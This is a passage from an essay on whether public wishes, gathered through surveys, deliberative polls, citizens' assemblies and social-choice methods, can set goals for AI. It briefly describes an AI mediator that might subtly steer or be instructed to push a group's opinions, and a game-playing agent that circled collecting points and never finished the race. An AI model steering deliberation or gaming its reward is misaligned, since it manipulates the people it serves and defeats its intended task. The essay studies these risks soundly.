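The final decision is harder to check from outside. All OpenAI staff can propose changes to the Model Spec, and a group from across the company approves them. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether its proposed wording matched what they had meant, though it would have been easy to ask a few hundred of them. It could also have told those who wanted tailored political content why it was worried about mass manipulation and then asked them again, since some might have changed their minds.

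## How wishes change when people learn and deliberate

Many people polled about superintelligence are thinking about it for the first time and answer within seconds. Someone who says that nobody should ever build it may be expressing a settled view or a first reaction that an evening of reading and discussion would change. An ordinary poll also gives people no chance to discuss other points of view, as *AI Mediation for Deliberation*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out.

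Deliberation means giving people information and time for discussion before they answer. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the result is still partly hypothetical, because it shows what the public would think if everyone had a better opportunity to consider the question. A company that builds its products around such answers will be serving users who never had that opportunity.

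### How a deliberative poll works

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a cross-section of the public, let them learn about and discuss a subject, and then survey them again. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several on AI. It ran the first in October 2023 with Meta, the owner of Facebook, and *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail.

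YouGov recruited people for this forum from its opt-in panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, though ideally organisers pick people at random from the whole population. It interviewed 16,344 panel members, a third of whom were interested in taking part. YouGov invited 3,974 of those interested and put the other 1,502 in a control group, which would answer both surveys without attending. 1,545 people took part, and 1,108 people in the control group finished both surveys.

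Participants received briefing materials, checked by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against each of 38 proposals about chatbots. Over a weekend, they met by video in small groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet people to talk, stepped in if someone was rude and moved the group from one proposal to the next. Each group agreed on questions for experts with competing views, who answered them in front of all the groups. Then everyone took the survey again.

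The control group shows how far opinion would have moved without the forum:

effect = (participants' rating after − before) − (control group's rating after − before)

For example, American participants rated the idea that a chatbot should use people's past conversations without telling them. Their average rating fell by 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The forum accounted for only 0.60 points of that drop, so the control group's rating must have fallen by almost 0.4 points too. Answering the first survey may have been enough to make some people think about their privacy.

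### What moved in the first forum

The table shows support for four proposals before and after the forum. An asterisk marks a country where the average rating changed significantly more than in the control group.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 42% → 30%* | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38%* | 44% → 34%* |
| Use them if the user knows and can delete them | 77% → 83%* | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88%* | 67% → 78%* |
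| Be as humanlike as possible, if the user knows it's an AI | 53% → 63% | 53% → 58% | 46% → 62%* | 47% → 52% |
| Allow any use, including romance, if the user is informed | 38% → 38% | 26% → 37%* | 30% → 37% | 37% → 37% |

Deliberation mostly strengthened people's existing wish to know what a chatbot is doing and be able to stop it. Few opinions reversed. Compared with the control group, the forum significantly changed ratings on 11 of 36 proposals in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Those 30 changes came from 144 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about seven, so the forum clearly had some effect. But a few of the 30 are probably due to chance, and the four in the United States aren't far above the two that chance would produce there.

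The German results are harder to interpret because participants there already differed significantly from the control group on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum. Five of the eight German effects were on those 13 proposals. In four of the five, participants moved towards the control group's starting position. In the fifth, on secretly using a chatbot's help in a relationship, participants hardly moved and the control group came closer to them. Discussion may have brought an unusual group closer to ordinary opinion. But when two groups start out this different, it is harder to be sure they would have changed in the same way without the forum.

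Some of the change came from people who had no view at first. When Americans considered whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should refuse questions outside that role, support for refusing rose from 43% to 58%. The share who didn't know fell by almost 11 points, while opposition fell by less than 3.

### Later forums on agents and AI glasses

Stanford and Meta held another forum in October 2024, on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. About 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part, and around 1,000 others were in control groups. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants wanted to actively choose what an agent remembers about them and to have it ask clarifying questions before producing anything. After deliberating, fewer agreed that more proactive agents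 are intrusive.

In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for a forum with 503 people in the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy for AI agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier tasks if the user had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants in both countries preferred agents adapted to their culture, but wanted the agent to ask about it instead of guessing from their location or language. Neither summary reports how far opinions moved or mentions a control group.

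Meta's forum on AI glasses in the same month has more detailed results, which Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports for 319 American participants. Opposition to glasses that automatically determine when to record rose from 55% to 73%, and support for recording only when the user tells them to rose from 73% to 86%. The share who wanted no rules for using the glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%. The report compares participants with a control group only before the forum, so some of these changes might have happened without it.

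Some participants thought glasses that process everything around them could help disabled people interpret their surroundings, for instance by reading text aloud, without the wearer having to keep giving permission. Others wanted the glasses to start recording automatically in an emergency. Most participants opposed automatic recording in general, but a flat rule against it would block uses that some of them wanted.

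People also become more positive about AI at these events. Stanford has ten before-and-after figures from the Meta forums for the share of people who think AI has a positive impact on their lives. The share rose in all ten cases, by between 1 point in South Africa and 12 in Turkey. In the United States, it rose from 50% to 54% in 2023 and from 38% to 47% in 2025, so the American participants in 2025 were less positive after deliberating than those in 2023 were beforehand.

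Learning may account for some of the increase. In a controlled experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, summarised in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, people were more supportive of using AI in decision-making once they knew more about specific uses. But people at the Meta forums also spent a weekend discussing AI at the invitation of a company that sells it, and some tried it. In the 2023 forum, the share of American participants who had ever used a chatbot like ChatGPT rose from 60% to 71%.

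### Citizens' assemblies and what officials did

A citizens' assembly goes further than a deliberative poll because its members write their own recommendations instead of rating someone else's. In French-speaking Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised one with the University of Geneva and the association Demoscan. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses, a much better starting point than an opt-in panel. *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that 734 residents answered a survey and 40 randomly selected citizens then agreed on 20 proposals, centred on privacy, transparency and human control.

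People in the region used AI heavily but worried about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy. They wanted to keep using it but stay in charge of it, much like the participants in Stanford's forums. The centre summed up their view in the title of its announcement, *AI, good servant, bad master*. A university ran the assembly, and the centre presents the report as guidance that policymakers don't have to follow.

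In May 2026 California's government invited every resident to answer questions online about AI, their work and the economy, and to suggest what the state should do. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) describes plans for a second phase, in which a smaller group reflecting the state's workforce would discuss these ideas live. According to Engaged California's *What we heard*, over 2,700 people took part in the surveys and discussions.

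According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), support was strongest for holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. Legal liability for AI companies was also the top choice in Anthropic's national survey, so people seem to want this with or without discussion. The concern about resources may have more to do with the format, since people who choose to answer a government's open call are more likely to be thinking about a local data centre.

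The California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you* had promised residents "not just another comment box that disappears into the void". The governor's October announcement said that the recommendations would help guide policy and add to California's existing AI laws, but it named no decision that they had changed. AB 2103, a bill before the California Legislature, would make Engaged California permanent, giving residents a regular way to be heard without obliging anyone to do what they ask.

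Companies have been similarly vague. Broxmeyer (2024) said in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that Meta was publishing the results of the 2023 forum so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit, and that it would hold more forums. Publishing the results is useful because outsiders can compare Meta's products with what participants wanted, for example by checking whether its chatbots let users see and delete their history.

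### Reaching more countries

Deliberative polls take a lot of time and money, so each covers only a few countries. The Collective Intelligence Project reaches more countries with its Global Dialogues, which are regular rounds of questions about AI. Its survey on sharing AI's gains, for example, included people in 64 countries. The Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes one round, developed with the organisers of the 2025 forum on agents, about how much people would trust an agent and how they would balance convenience, privacy, speed and oversight.

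If the two methods used identical questions, the Global Dialogues would show how initial views differ between countries, and the forums would show whether discussion narrows those differences. Discussion doesn't always narrow them. In the 2023 forum, the share of Spanish participants who wanted humanlike chatbots rose from 38% to 54%, while support in Germany fell slightly, from 42% to 40%.

An earlier project used similar online dialogues to write policies for AI assistants. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) reports that participants became more likely to think the public had useful insights into how assistants should answer difficult questions. This change isn't very surprising, because participants had just spent time contributing their own views.

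### The Habermas Machine

Some researchers use AI to help groups agree. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement through reasoned discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

Each member of a small group writes their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model then drafts many statements that the group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines these rankings to find the drafts with the broadest support. Members criticise the leading statement, the system uses their criticisms to write new versions, and the members choose between them.

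Across all the experiments, 5,734 people in the UK took part. One experiment compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a participant chosen at random to write for the group. People preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' opinions often moved closer together afterwards. The successful statements followed the majority's position but included points from people who disagreed. An online citizens' assembly with a representative British sample produced similar results.

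The 56% is a fairly small lead over an untrained volunteer, and a professional mediator might have won, but one professional can't mediate for thousands of small groups at once. The participants also never spoke to one another. They read a summary of other people's views, which is quicker than a conversation but leaves out much of what can change someone's mind, such as hearing a nurse describe a mistake an AI made on her ward.

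The questions were about British politics, so the experiments don't show what people want from AI. A developer could use the same method to write instructions for a chatbot, but a statement that everyone accepts may be too vague to train on. For example, "AI should respect privacy while remaining useful" would probably do well in a vote without settling what a chatbot should do when privacy and usefulness conflict.

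### The moral graph

Collective Constitutional AI left conflicts between values for the model to resolve. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, instead ask people which value should take priority in a particular situation.

Participants read a difficult message sent to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A chatbot interviews them about what an AI should pay attention to when it replies, and turns their answer into a short description of a value. Participants then see pairs of values, each with a story about someone who moved from one to the other, and say whether that person became wiser. Each yes counts towards an arrow from the first value to the second. The arrows form a *moral graph*, and the values with the most support from these arrows are treated as the wisest for that situation.

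This could help the chatbot answer the office manager's question about how long her father has to live. One participant might propose complete honesty, and another might propose first finding out how much she wants to know. If most people think that someone who moves from the first value to the second has become wiser, the chatbot has guidance for her question that a list of principles wouldn't provide. For a question about the dose of his medicine, people might think the opposite move is wiser.

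The researchers tested this on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive messages. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value didn't come out as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience often ranked at the top, including those of women who had sought advice about abortion, although these women had no extra votes.

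That last result is the most promising, because it suggests that people can recognise a better answer than their own. But there is little evidence that the winning values are wiser. Feeling well represented shows that people were satisfied, not that the values were wise. An AI also helped write both the values and the stories, and a touching story could make almost any change of mind look like an improvement.

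### Are the new opinions better?

People know more after deliberating, which is one reason to trust the opinions they form. In the forum on AI glasses, the share who could define an AI *hallucination* (a false statement that a model presents as fact) rose from 38% to 55%. But participants learned much less about how AI works. Only 13% could say what kind of data language models use, hardly more than before. Meanwhile, the share with no opinion on always-on recording fell from 13% to 4%.

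Whether this gap matters depends on the question. People don't need to understand training data to decide whether a stranger's glasses should film them on the bus. But when they are asked, for example, whether companies can keep a superintelligence under control, people who have learned the vocabulary but not the mechanics could become more confident without becoming better judges.

The briefing materials could also account for most of the change in opinion. Stanford has outside experts check them for balance, and the result on always-on glasses suggests that Meta's sponsorship didn't simply lead participants to approve whatever the company might want to sell. A better test would separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion. For *California Considers*, a poll on the state's future with more than 700 participants, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used two control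 groups, one that saw the briefing video and one that didn't. The forums on AI could do the same. If people who only watched the video changed their minds as much as the participants did, companies could drop the weekend of discussion, but the results would depend on who made the video.

Even a balanced briefing covers only the proposals the organisers chose. Participants in the glasses forum could say who should decide when people wear the glasses, but not whether Meta should spend its money on something else. A citizens' assembly that writes its own proposals has more freedom.

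Of the people YouGov invited to the 2023 forum, 39% came. Weighting corrected for their age, sex and education, but people who give up a weekend to discuss AI may be unusually curious about it. Drawing the control group from people who had also expressed interest helps to isolate the effect of the forum, but it doesn't show how the people who said no would have reacted.

Using AI to run the discussion could make this worse. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a deliberation, and expected lower quality from it, when they learned that AI would be involved. Their reaction depended on their attitude to AI. When the subject is also AI, the people most likely to stay away are those whose objections the others most need to hear. Organisers could offer them a group with a human moderator.

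Nobody knows how long the changes last. The 2023 forum surveyed people once before the event and once after it, so its results can't distinguish opinions that faded within a month from those that lasted for years. A third survey of both groups six months later would be cheap, since Stanford already has their email addresses. If the changes had faded, a company would have less reason to prefer the considered opinions to what its users think now. Fading wouldn't prove that the considered opinions were worse, though, because people forget good arguments as well as bad ones.

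### Can an AI mediator steer the group?

An AI that summarises a discussion could favour one side in small ways that nobody notices. In the glasses forum, 20% of participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. Some of them may have meant only that it repeatedly prompted them to consider the other side, as it was meant to.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) directly tested whether an AI steers people's opinions. Before a group discussion, some participants reflected on their views with an AI's guidance, some did a fixed exercise, and a control group did neither. By the end, opinions had shifted in the same direction in all three conditions, by an average of 0.73 points with the AI, 0.76 with the fixed exercise and 0.79 in the control group. So this AI doesn't seem to have steered people's opinions. However,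 opinions within groups converged most among those who had prepared with it. They may have understood one another better, or the AI may have led them all to think about the issue in a similar way.

Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes another test, which compares an AI's influence with that of human discussion. Researchers took four earlier deliberative polls with 2,460 participants and had over 4,000 Americans discuss one of the same topics with one of six leading AI models. A control group chatted with an AI about travel. The conversations changed people's views, tending to move them in the same direction as the polls had. This is reassuring if deliberation improves opinions, but the test can't be used on a question that no group has yet discussed.

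These experiments also used AIs that had not been told to persuade people. A government or company that wanted a particular result could tell its mediator to push for it. The simplest protection is to let people check the mediator's work. Weinberg (2026), in *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking*, argues that people need to know that an AI is passing on human concerns in human words and not making up its own. Organisers could publish the original comments next to each summary and ask the commenters whether the summary is accurate.

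### Deliberating about superintelligence

The Stanford forums on AI described here all dealt with products or existing systems. None addressed whether companies should build superintelligence, so it is unclear whether, after a weekend of discussion, a majority would still want to wait until it is safe.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of AI companies and governments. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign launched in 2026, wants to make such deliberation part of international AI governance. A global assembly would be hard to recruit, and its decisions would be harder to enforce, but a national deliberative poll on the same subject would require only methods that Stanford has already used. Participants could hear from researchers who expect AI to cure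 diseases and from others who expect to lose control of it, and then say how many years of delay they would accept.

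## Whether public wishes can serve as goals for an AI

A developer who wanted to train a powerful AI to pursue what the public wants would be relying on an argument with four premises:

1. People's wishes should guide what powerful AI does.
2. Surveys can reveal those wishes.
3. Someone can combine the answers fairly.
4. Developers can state the result precisely enough to train an AI on it.

Each premise is partly true, but the argument needs all four to hold at once.

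### Should people's wishes decide?

Powerful AI will affect nearly everyone, and if the public doesn't choose its goals, a few people at AI companies will. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that this would be wrong even if those few people had discovered the true moral theory, because they couldn't prove it to everyone else and so would be imposing their values on people who reasonably disagree. A public vote also gives a decision legitimacy, because people have endorsed it themselves.

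Gabriel gives three reasons why people's preferences can be a bad guide to what an AI should do. People sometimes want things that harm them, because they are misinformed or addicted. They also have preferences about how others live, including their sexuality, and some of these preferences are malicious. And people may hope for less because they have never had much. The Nigerian workshop groups who wanted AI to help students succeed despite their schools' problems may have been realistic, or they may have given up on better schools, and an AI that took their wish as its goal would have no reason to find out which.

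An AI could instead aim at people's interests, such as health, security and education, which Gabriel thinks people disagree about less. But somebody would then have to decide what is good for people who don't agree. Suppose an AI concludes that the office manager would be happier without her job, and she says she wants to keep it. Most people would want the AI to listen to her. Gabriel proposes combining the two approaches, so that an AI follows people's directions within moral limits, such as a rule against harming others.

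Surveys also leave out some of those affected, because young children, animals and people not yet born can't answer them. So the first premise is convincing if it means that public wishes should count for a lot, but not if it means that they should decide everything.

### Can surveys reveal what people want?

Academic surveys on AI often fall short of basic standards. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers on surveys of the public. Only 14 claimed to have representative samples, and the papers used the word "representative" inconsistently. Ten didn't say where they had found their respondents. In 38, the researchers didn't report testing their questions or other materials before collecting data, so respondents apparently had no say in the design, though some researchers may have run tests without mentioning them.

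Testing matters because people can understand a question differently from the person who wrote it. While preparing a pilot survey in six countries, Tahaei and colleagues learned that Japanese readers could take the word "story" to mean either a factual account or a rumour. They also discarded 12 responses that looked AI-written or copied from the internet.

The review covered papers from computing conferences and two journals, but left out polling organisations such as Pew and Gallup, which have much more survey experience. The review therefore gives good reason to distrust a typical academic survey about AI, but little reason to doubt the finding that most Americans think AI is developing too fast, which several pollsters have replicated.

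The main difficulty is that people may not yet have a settled wish to report, and better methods wouldn't change that. Support for a ban on more powerful AI depends heavily on the alternative offered, and some opinions change after a weekend of discussion. Watching what people do instead of asking them wouldn't help much either. Gabriel notes that behaviour reveals preferences only about choices people have faced, and nobody has yet had to choose how a superintelligence should behave.

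The second premise therefore holds best for broad wishes that appear in many differently worded polls, such as the wish for human control. It is much weaker for specific instructions about technology that doesn't exist yet.

### A vote that goes round in a circle

Even if surveys measured everyone's wishes perfectly, a developer would still have to combine them. Suppose 300 people, in three equal groups, rank three priorities for AI policy: finding cures, protecting jobs and developing AI more slowly.

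| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (100 people) | Cures | Job protection | Slower development |
| B (100 people) | Job protection | Slower development | Cures |
| C (100 people) | Slower development | Cures | Job protection |

Cures beat job protection by 200 votes to 100, because groups A and C both rank cures higher. Job protection beats slower development by the same margin, with the votes of A and B. But slower development also beats cures by that margin, with the votes of B and C. Whichever priority the developer picks, two-thirds of people would have preferred the same alternative.

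Everyone in this example has a sensible ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. This gives a lot of power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If people first choose between cures and job protection, and the winner then faces slower development, slower development wins. If the first vote is between slower development and cures, job protection wins the second. If the first is between job protection and slower development, cures win the second. A method that treated all the people and all the options equally would have to declare a three-way tie.

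There is no evidence that the public is split like this, partly because pollsters rarely ask for complete rankings. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to compare guardrails, a ban and no regulation in pairs, the majority preferences formed a consistent order. The example shows only that "do what the majority wants" can have no answer.

### What Arrow proved

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain his theorem in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Arrow looked for a method that could turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking without circles. He added two conditions. If everyone prefers cures to job protection, the collective ranking should place cures above job protection. And the collective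 order of those two should depend only on how people rank them against each other, not on what people think of slower development.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets all these conditions. This doesn't rule out fair combination, but any other method must break at least one condition. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual choice is to give up the last one. Many methods then remain, but they can disagree about which option wins. Their paper gives an example with 23 voters, shown here with the same three priorities as the options.

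| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Cures | Job protection | Slower development |
| 4 | Cures | Slower development | Job protection |
| 9 | Job protection | Slower development | Cures |
| 4 | Slower development | Cures | Job protection |
| 2 | Slower development | Job protection | Cures |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Slower development wins with 25 points, ahead of job protection with 24 and cures with 20. Instant-runoff voting first eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is slower development. Four of its six voters then go to cures, which beat job protection by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. The majorities again form a circle, so the method drops the narrowest, the 12 to 11 for cures over job protection, and job protection wins.

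All three methods are reasonable, and each produces a different winner. A developer who announced that the public had chosen cures would be omitting that this result depended on the developer's choice of method.

AI companies already combine people's preferences in this way, often without describing it as voting. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain what happens when a developer trains a reward model on people's comparisons of chatbot responses. Under ideal conditions, the standard method ranks the responses in the same order as a Borda count would. A response's score reflects how often people prefer it to another response picked at random:

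Borda score of a response = average share of people who prefer it to each alternative

Training a chatbot on people's comparisons favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, which may be one reason a chatbot sounds bland. Many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice. When they do, the method ranks responses by how many comparisons they win, so a narrow victory counts as much as a unanimous one.

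The list of options can also change the result. Suppose people may choose only one priority, and 52% choose cures while 48% choose slower development. If the pollster splits the first option into "cure cancer" and "cure Alzheimer's" and each gets 26%, slower development comes first, although nobody has changed their mind. Conitzer and colleagues make the same point with a restaurant whose two floors appear as separate options. This is a practical problem for chatbots because a model can produce dozens of versions of nearly the same answer.

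### Ratings and bargains

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, which don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose the three groups of 100 instead rate each priority from 0 to 10.

| Group | Cures | Job protection | Slower development |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The rankings are the same as before, but there is now a winner, because group B likes slower development almost as much as its first choice. The result depends on treating one person's 9 as equal to another's, which nobody can check.

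Ratings also give people a reason to exaggerate. If group A raises its rating of job protection from 5 to 10, the average rises to 6.7 and slower development, which A likes least, no longer wins. Using the median can help when people are rating just one thing. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people rate a response 6 and a third honestly thinks it deserves 3. If the third person answers 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. The median doesn't help in the table above, because group A's exaggeration would raise job protection's median from 5 to 10, ahead of slower development's 9.

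People answering today's surveys have little reason to exaggerate, because hardly anything depends on their answers. They would have much more reason to exaggerate if the results set the goals of a powerful AI, so a method that works in research might not work for that purpose.

Comparisons of two responses, the usual material for training chatbots, contain even less information about strength of feeling. Halpern and colleagues note that if each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population can look exactly like one that is bitterly and evenly divided. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart. The second comparison seems worth the small extra effort, because it would help show whether a compromise would please people.

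Bargaining also changes the problem by letting people create new options. Group A could get AI systems designed for drug research, B wage insurance, and C a delay on the most powerful general systems. All three might prefer this package to a one-in-three chance of getting their first choice. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on a website about AI alignment, describes a form of bargaining in which everyone has a limited amount of influence to spend. For example, a minority that cares intensely about animals could spend most of its influence on protecting them and win, because few others strongly want to harm them.

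The outcome of bargaining depends on what happens if nobody agrees. Suppose the rule is that a randomly chosen person then gets to decide everything, and that 1% of people would use this power to torment everyone else. If a good outcome is worth +1 to each of the others and torment is worth −100, their expected value without a deal is:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

That is worse than nothing, so the 99% would give up almost everything to avoid it, and the 1% could demand nearly all the benefits of AI. A note added to the Arbital article in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting this flaw and accepts that it rules out random dictatorship as the starting point. A fairer fallback might be for the AI to do nothing, though that would suit people who don't want it built.

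A developer can also avoid choosing a single winner by using methods, discussed by Halpern and colleagues, that pick among the options at random with probabilities based on people's preferences. In the first example, each priority would have a one-in-three chance. This could work for a chatbot, which answers millions of questions and can give different answers to the same contested question. It would be a strange way to decide whether to build superintelligence, because that choice can't vary from case to case.

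So the third premise is partly true. There are several fair ways to combine people's answers, but fairness alone is not enough to choose between them. The choice can decide the result.

### What "cure disease" leaves open

Curing disease is probably the best candidate for a shared goal, since it was Americans' top hope in Anthropic's national survey. But as an instruction it leaves out most of what an AI would need to know:

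- *Cost*: how much money, electricity and laboratory space the AI may use, and whether it may take them from schools or other research.
- *Risk*: how much testing a drug needs. If a drug would save 100,000 lives a year, two more years of trials could cost 200,000 lives, but skipping them could expose millions of people to a dangerous side effect.
- *Consent*: whether the AI may use people's medical records without asking, and what it should do about someone with an infectious disease who refuses treatment.
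- *Who is treated first*: the people who are most ill, the youngest, the poorest, those who can pay, or the largest group with the same disease.

It isn't even clear what counts as a disease. Some people would include ageing, and some deaf people would object to including deafness.

Systems that pursue a badly specified goal can do absurd things. Gabriel mentions an AI trained to score points in a boat-racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A modern language model is much better at working out what people mean. If told to cure disease, it would understand that it shouldn't do so by killing the patients. But common sense doesn't settle how long a drug trial should last or whether the office manager's father comes before a child in another country. The model would have to fill these gaps, and its answers would depend largely on how the developer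 had trained it, so the company would decide much of the policy even if the public had chosen the goal.

Making the goal more precise would probably reduce support for it. Some people who chose "curing disease" would stop supporting it if the option added "starting with the poorest countries", and others would stop if it added "starting with those who can pay". Official statements of AI ethics have a similar problem. Gabriel cites a review of 84 of them that found broad agreement on principles including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what the principles meant and how to apply them.

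Training can also fail to capture a wish that everyone shares. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple type of reward model can score one response below another even when everyone preferred the first. This can happen because the model must fit all the comparisons with the same few parameters, and may get one wrong in order to fit the rest. No ordinary voting method would make this mistake, though the proof shows only that such cases exist, not that they are common.

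The fourth premise is more plausible for wishes about conduct. A developer can train a chatbot to admit uncertainty and then check whether it does, even though people differ over what being truthful means. Collective Constitutional AI showed that training on publicly written rules is feasible, but its rules covered how a chatbot should answer, not how it should run a medical research programme.

### Agreeing on a procedure instead

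People who disagree about goals might still agree on how to choose them. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe, supervised by Beth Barnes, tested this in three surveys of Americans before ChatGPT came out. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* summarises the first two. In the first survey, about 1,000 people disagreed strongly about moral questions such as abortion, but generally supported settling policy through democracy, a debate between well-meaning experts or long reflection. Respondents still supported most of these procedures when asked to imagine a wise future society using them and reaching the opposite of their own view on abortion.

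This is encouraging, but people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown in a survey. Most respondents also expected the procedures to lead towards their own views, which makes a procedure easier to accept. In the second survey, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tried to make people disagree, and support fell when the decision-makers' political or moral views differed from the respondent's.

Willingness to accept the results fell much further when AIs made the decisions. The first survey described future people who were brilliant, well educated and determined to find the best solution, and the second described AIs with the same qualities. The questions were otherwise the same, though some of the drop could come from the surveys having different respondents. Many people seem to care about who decides as well as how well they decide.

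The third survey asked 1,000 people directly about the instructions for a very capable AI. It could be a personal assistant, a government adviser or a robot worker, and respondents considered five ways of instructing it:

- The company that made it decides.
- The values of the people using it decide.
- The AI asks a wide range of people what they prefer.
- The AI does what it believes its users would do if they had a very long time to think.
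- The AI considers many possible outcomes and takes the action it believes is best for society.

Some respondents said how the AI should get its instructions, and others said how far they would trust it. Seeking the best outcome for society did best overall, and letting the company choose did worst. Following the users' values did well for the assistant and the robot but not for the government adviser, which makes sense because an adviser's users are politicians and its advice affects everyone else.

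The winning option had an advantage because hardly anyone opposes the best outcome for society. It left the AI to define "best", and the question didn't mention that the best outcome for society could be bad for the respondent. People may have chosen it because it sounded good. The result for companies is more informative because letting the company decide is close to how things work now.

Every option in the third survey involved a powerful AI, so respondents couldn't ask for humans to decide instead. This may explain why they liked an AI that used its own judgement about what is best for society, although people in the previous survey didn't want AIs to settle moral disputes. The surveys also took place before most people had used a capable chatbot. In early trials of the third survey, respondents' answers showed that they hadn't understood what kind of AI the researchers meant, and it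 took five attempts to find a description that worked. Researchers should repeat these surveys now, with a human decision-maker among the options.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal is to give an AI the goal of fulfilling the wishes people would have under better conditions, instead of those they have now. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this *coherent extrapolated volition* and described it as what humanity would wish for if everyone knew more, thought faster and were closer to the kind of person they hope to be (Yudkowsky, 2004). In his simplest example, someone wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helpful friend who knew this wouldn't just hand over box A.

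The AI would predict what each person would want after learning the facts, hearing the arguments and growing up further alongside other people. It would act only where these predicted wishes largely agreed. In Yudkowsky's original essay, people's wishes could stop something more easily than they could make it happen, and a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. He soon decided that such rules might not belong in the starting design, because they could make it too hard to agree on a better design.

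This has an advantage over training on survey answers because it allows for moral progress. The Arbital article suggests that if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence around their own values, they would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. People today may be making equally bad mistakes.

The best objection is that nobody could check the result. If the AI announced that a wiser humanity would want something most people now find horrifying, people could not tell whether it had discovered a moral truth or made an error. People's improved wishes might also be selfish. The Arbital article considers a case in which 90% of people, even after reflection, would be happy to own artificial beings as slaves. It proposes a veto based on the improved wishes of those who contributed to the project. That would prevent some disasters but give the contributors a power that nobody else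 had.

Supporters can reply that the AI would leave people alone wherever their improved wishes diverged, and that it should shut down safely if it couldn't work out those wishes. The article also says the idea is far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at advanced AI. So coherent extrapolated volition usefully describes what it would mean to help people who can be wrong about what they want, but it gives a developer in 2026 nothing to train on. A deliberative poll is a very small step in the same direction, with the advantage that real people give the answers and can object to the summary.

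### Fair principles and better voting

Gabriel proposes looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, and suggests three ways to find them. The first is to identify principles, such as basic human rights, that people already share for different reasons. The second, from the philosopher John Rawls, is to ask what people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably want human control, and might insist that AI benefit the worst-off. The third is to let people decide through voting and public discussion.

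Surveys could help with the first and third. The large majorities for human control, for instance, suggest a principle that many people could share. Surveys are less useful for the second, because respondents know who they are. In the self-driving car surveys, for example, people probably pictured themselves as passengers.

The main weakness of shared principles is that they tend to be vague. Protection from violence has wide support but doesn't specify what an AI should work on, while a right to health care gives it more to do but has less support. Gabriel accepts this, and says a good process must produce concrete guidance and include people whom earlier efforts left out. He is describing what success would look like more than how to achieve it. But vague principles can still rule things out, which is valuable when the technology is powerful.

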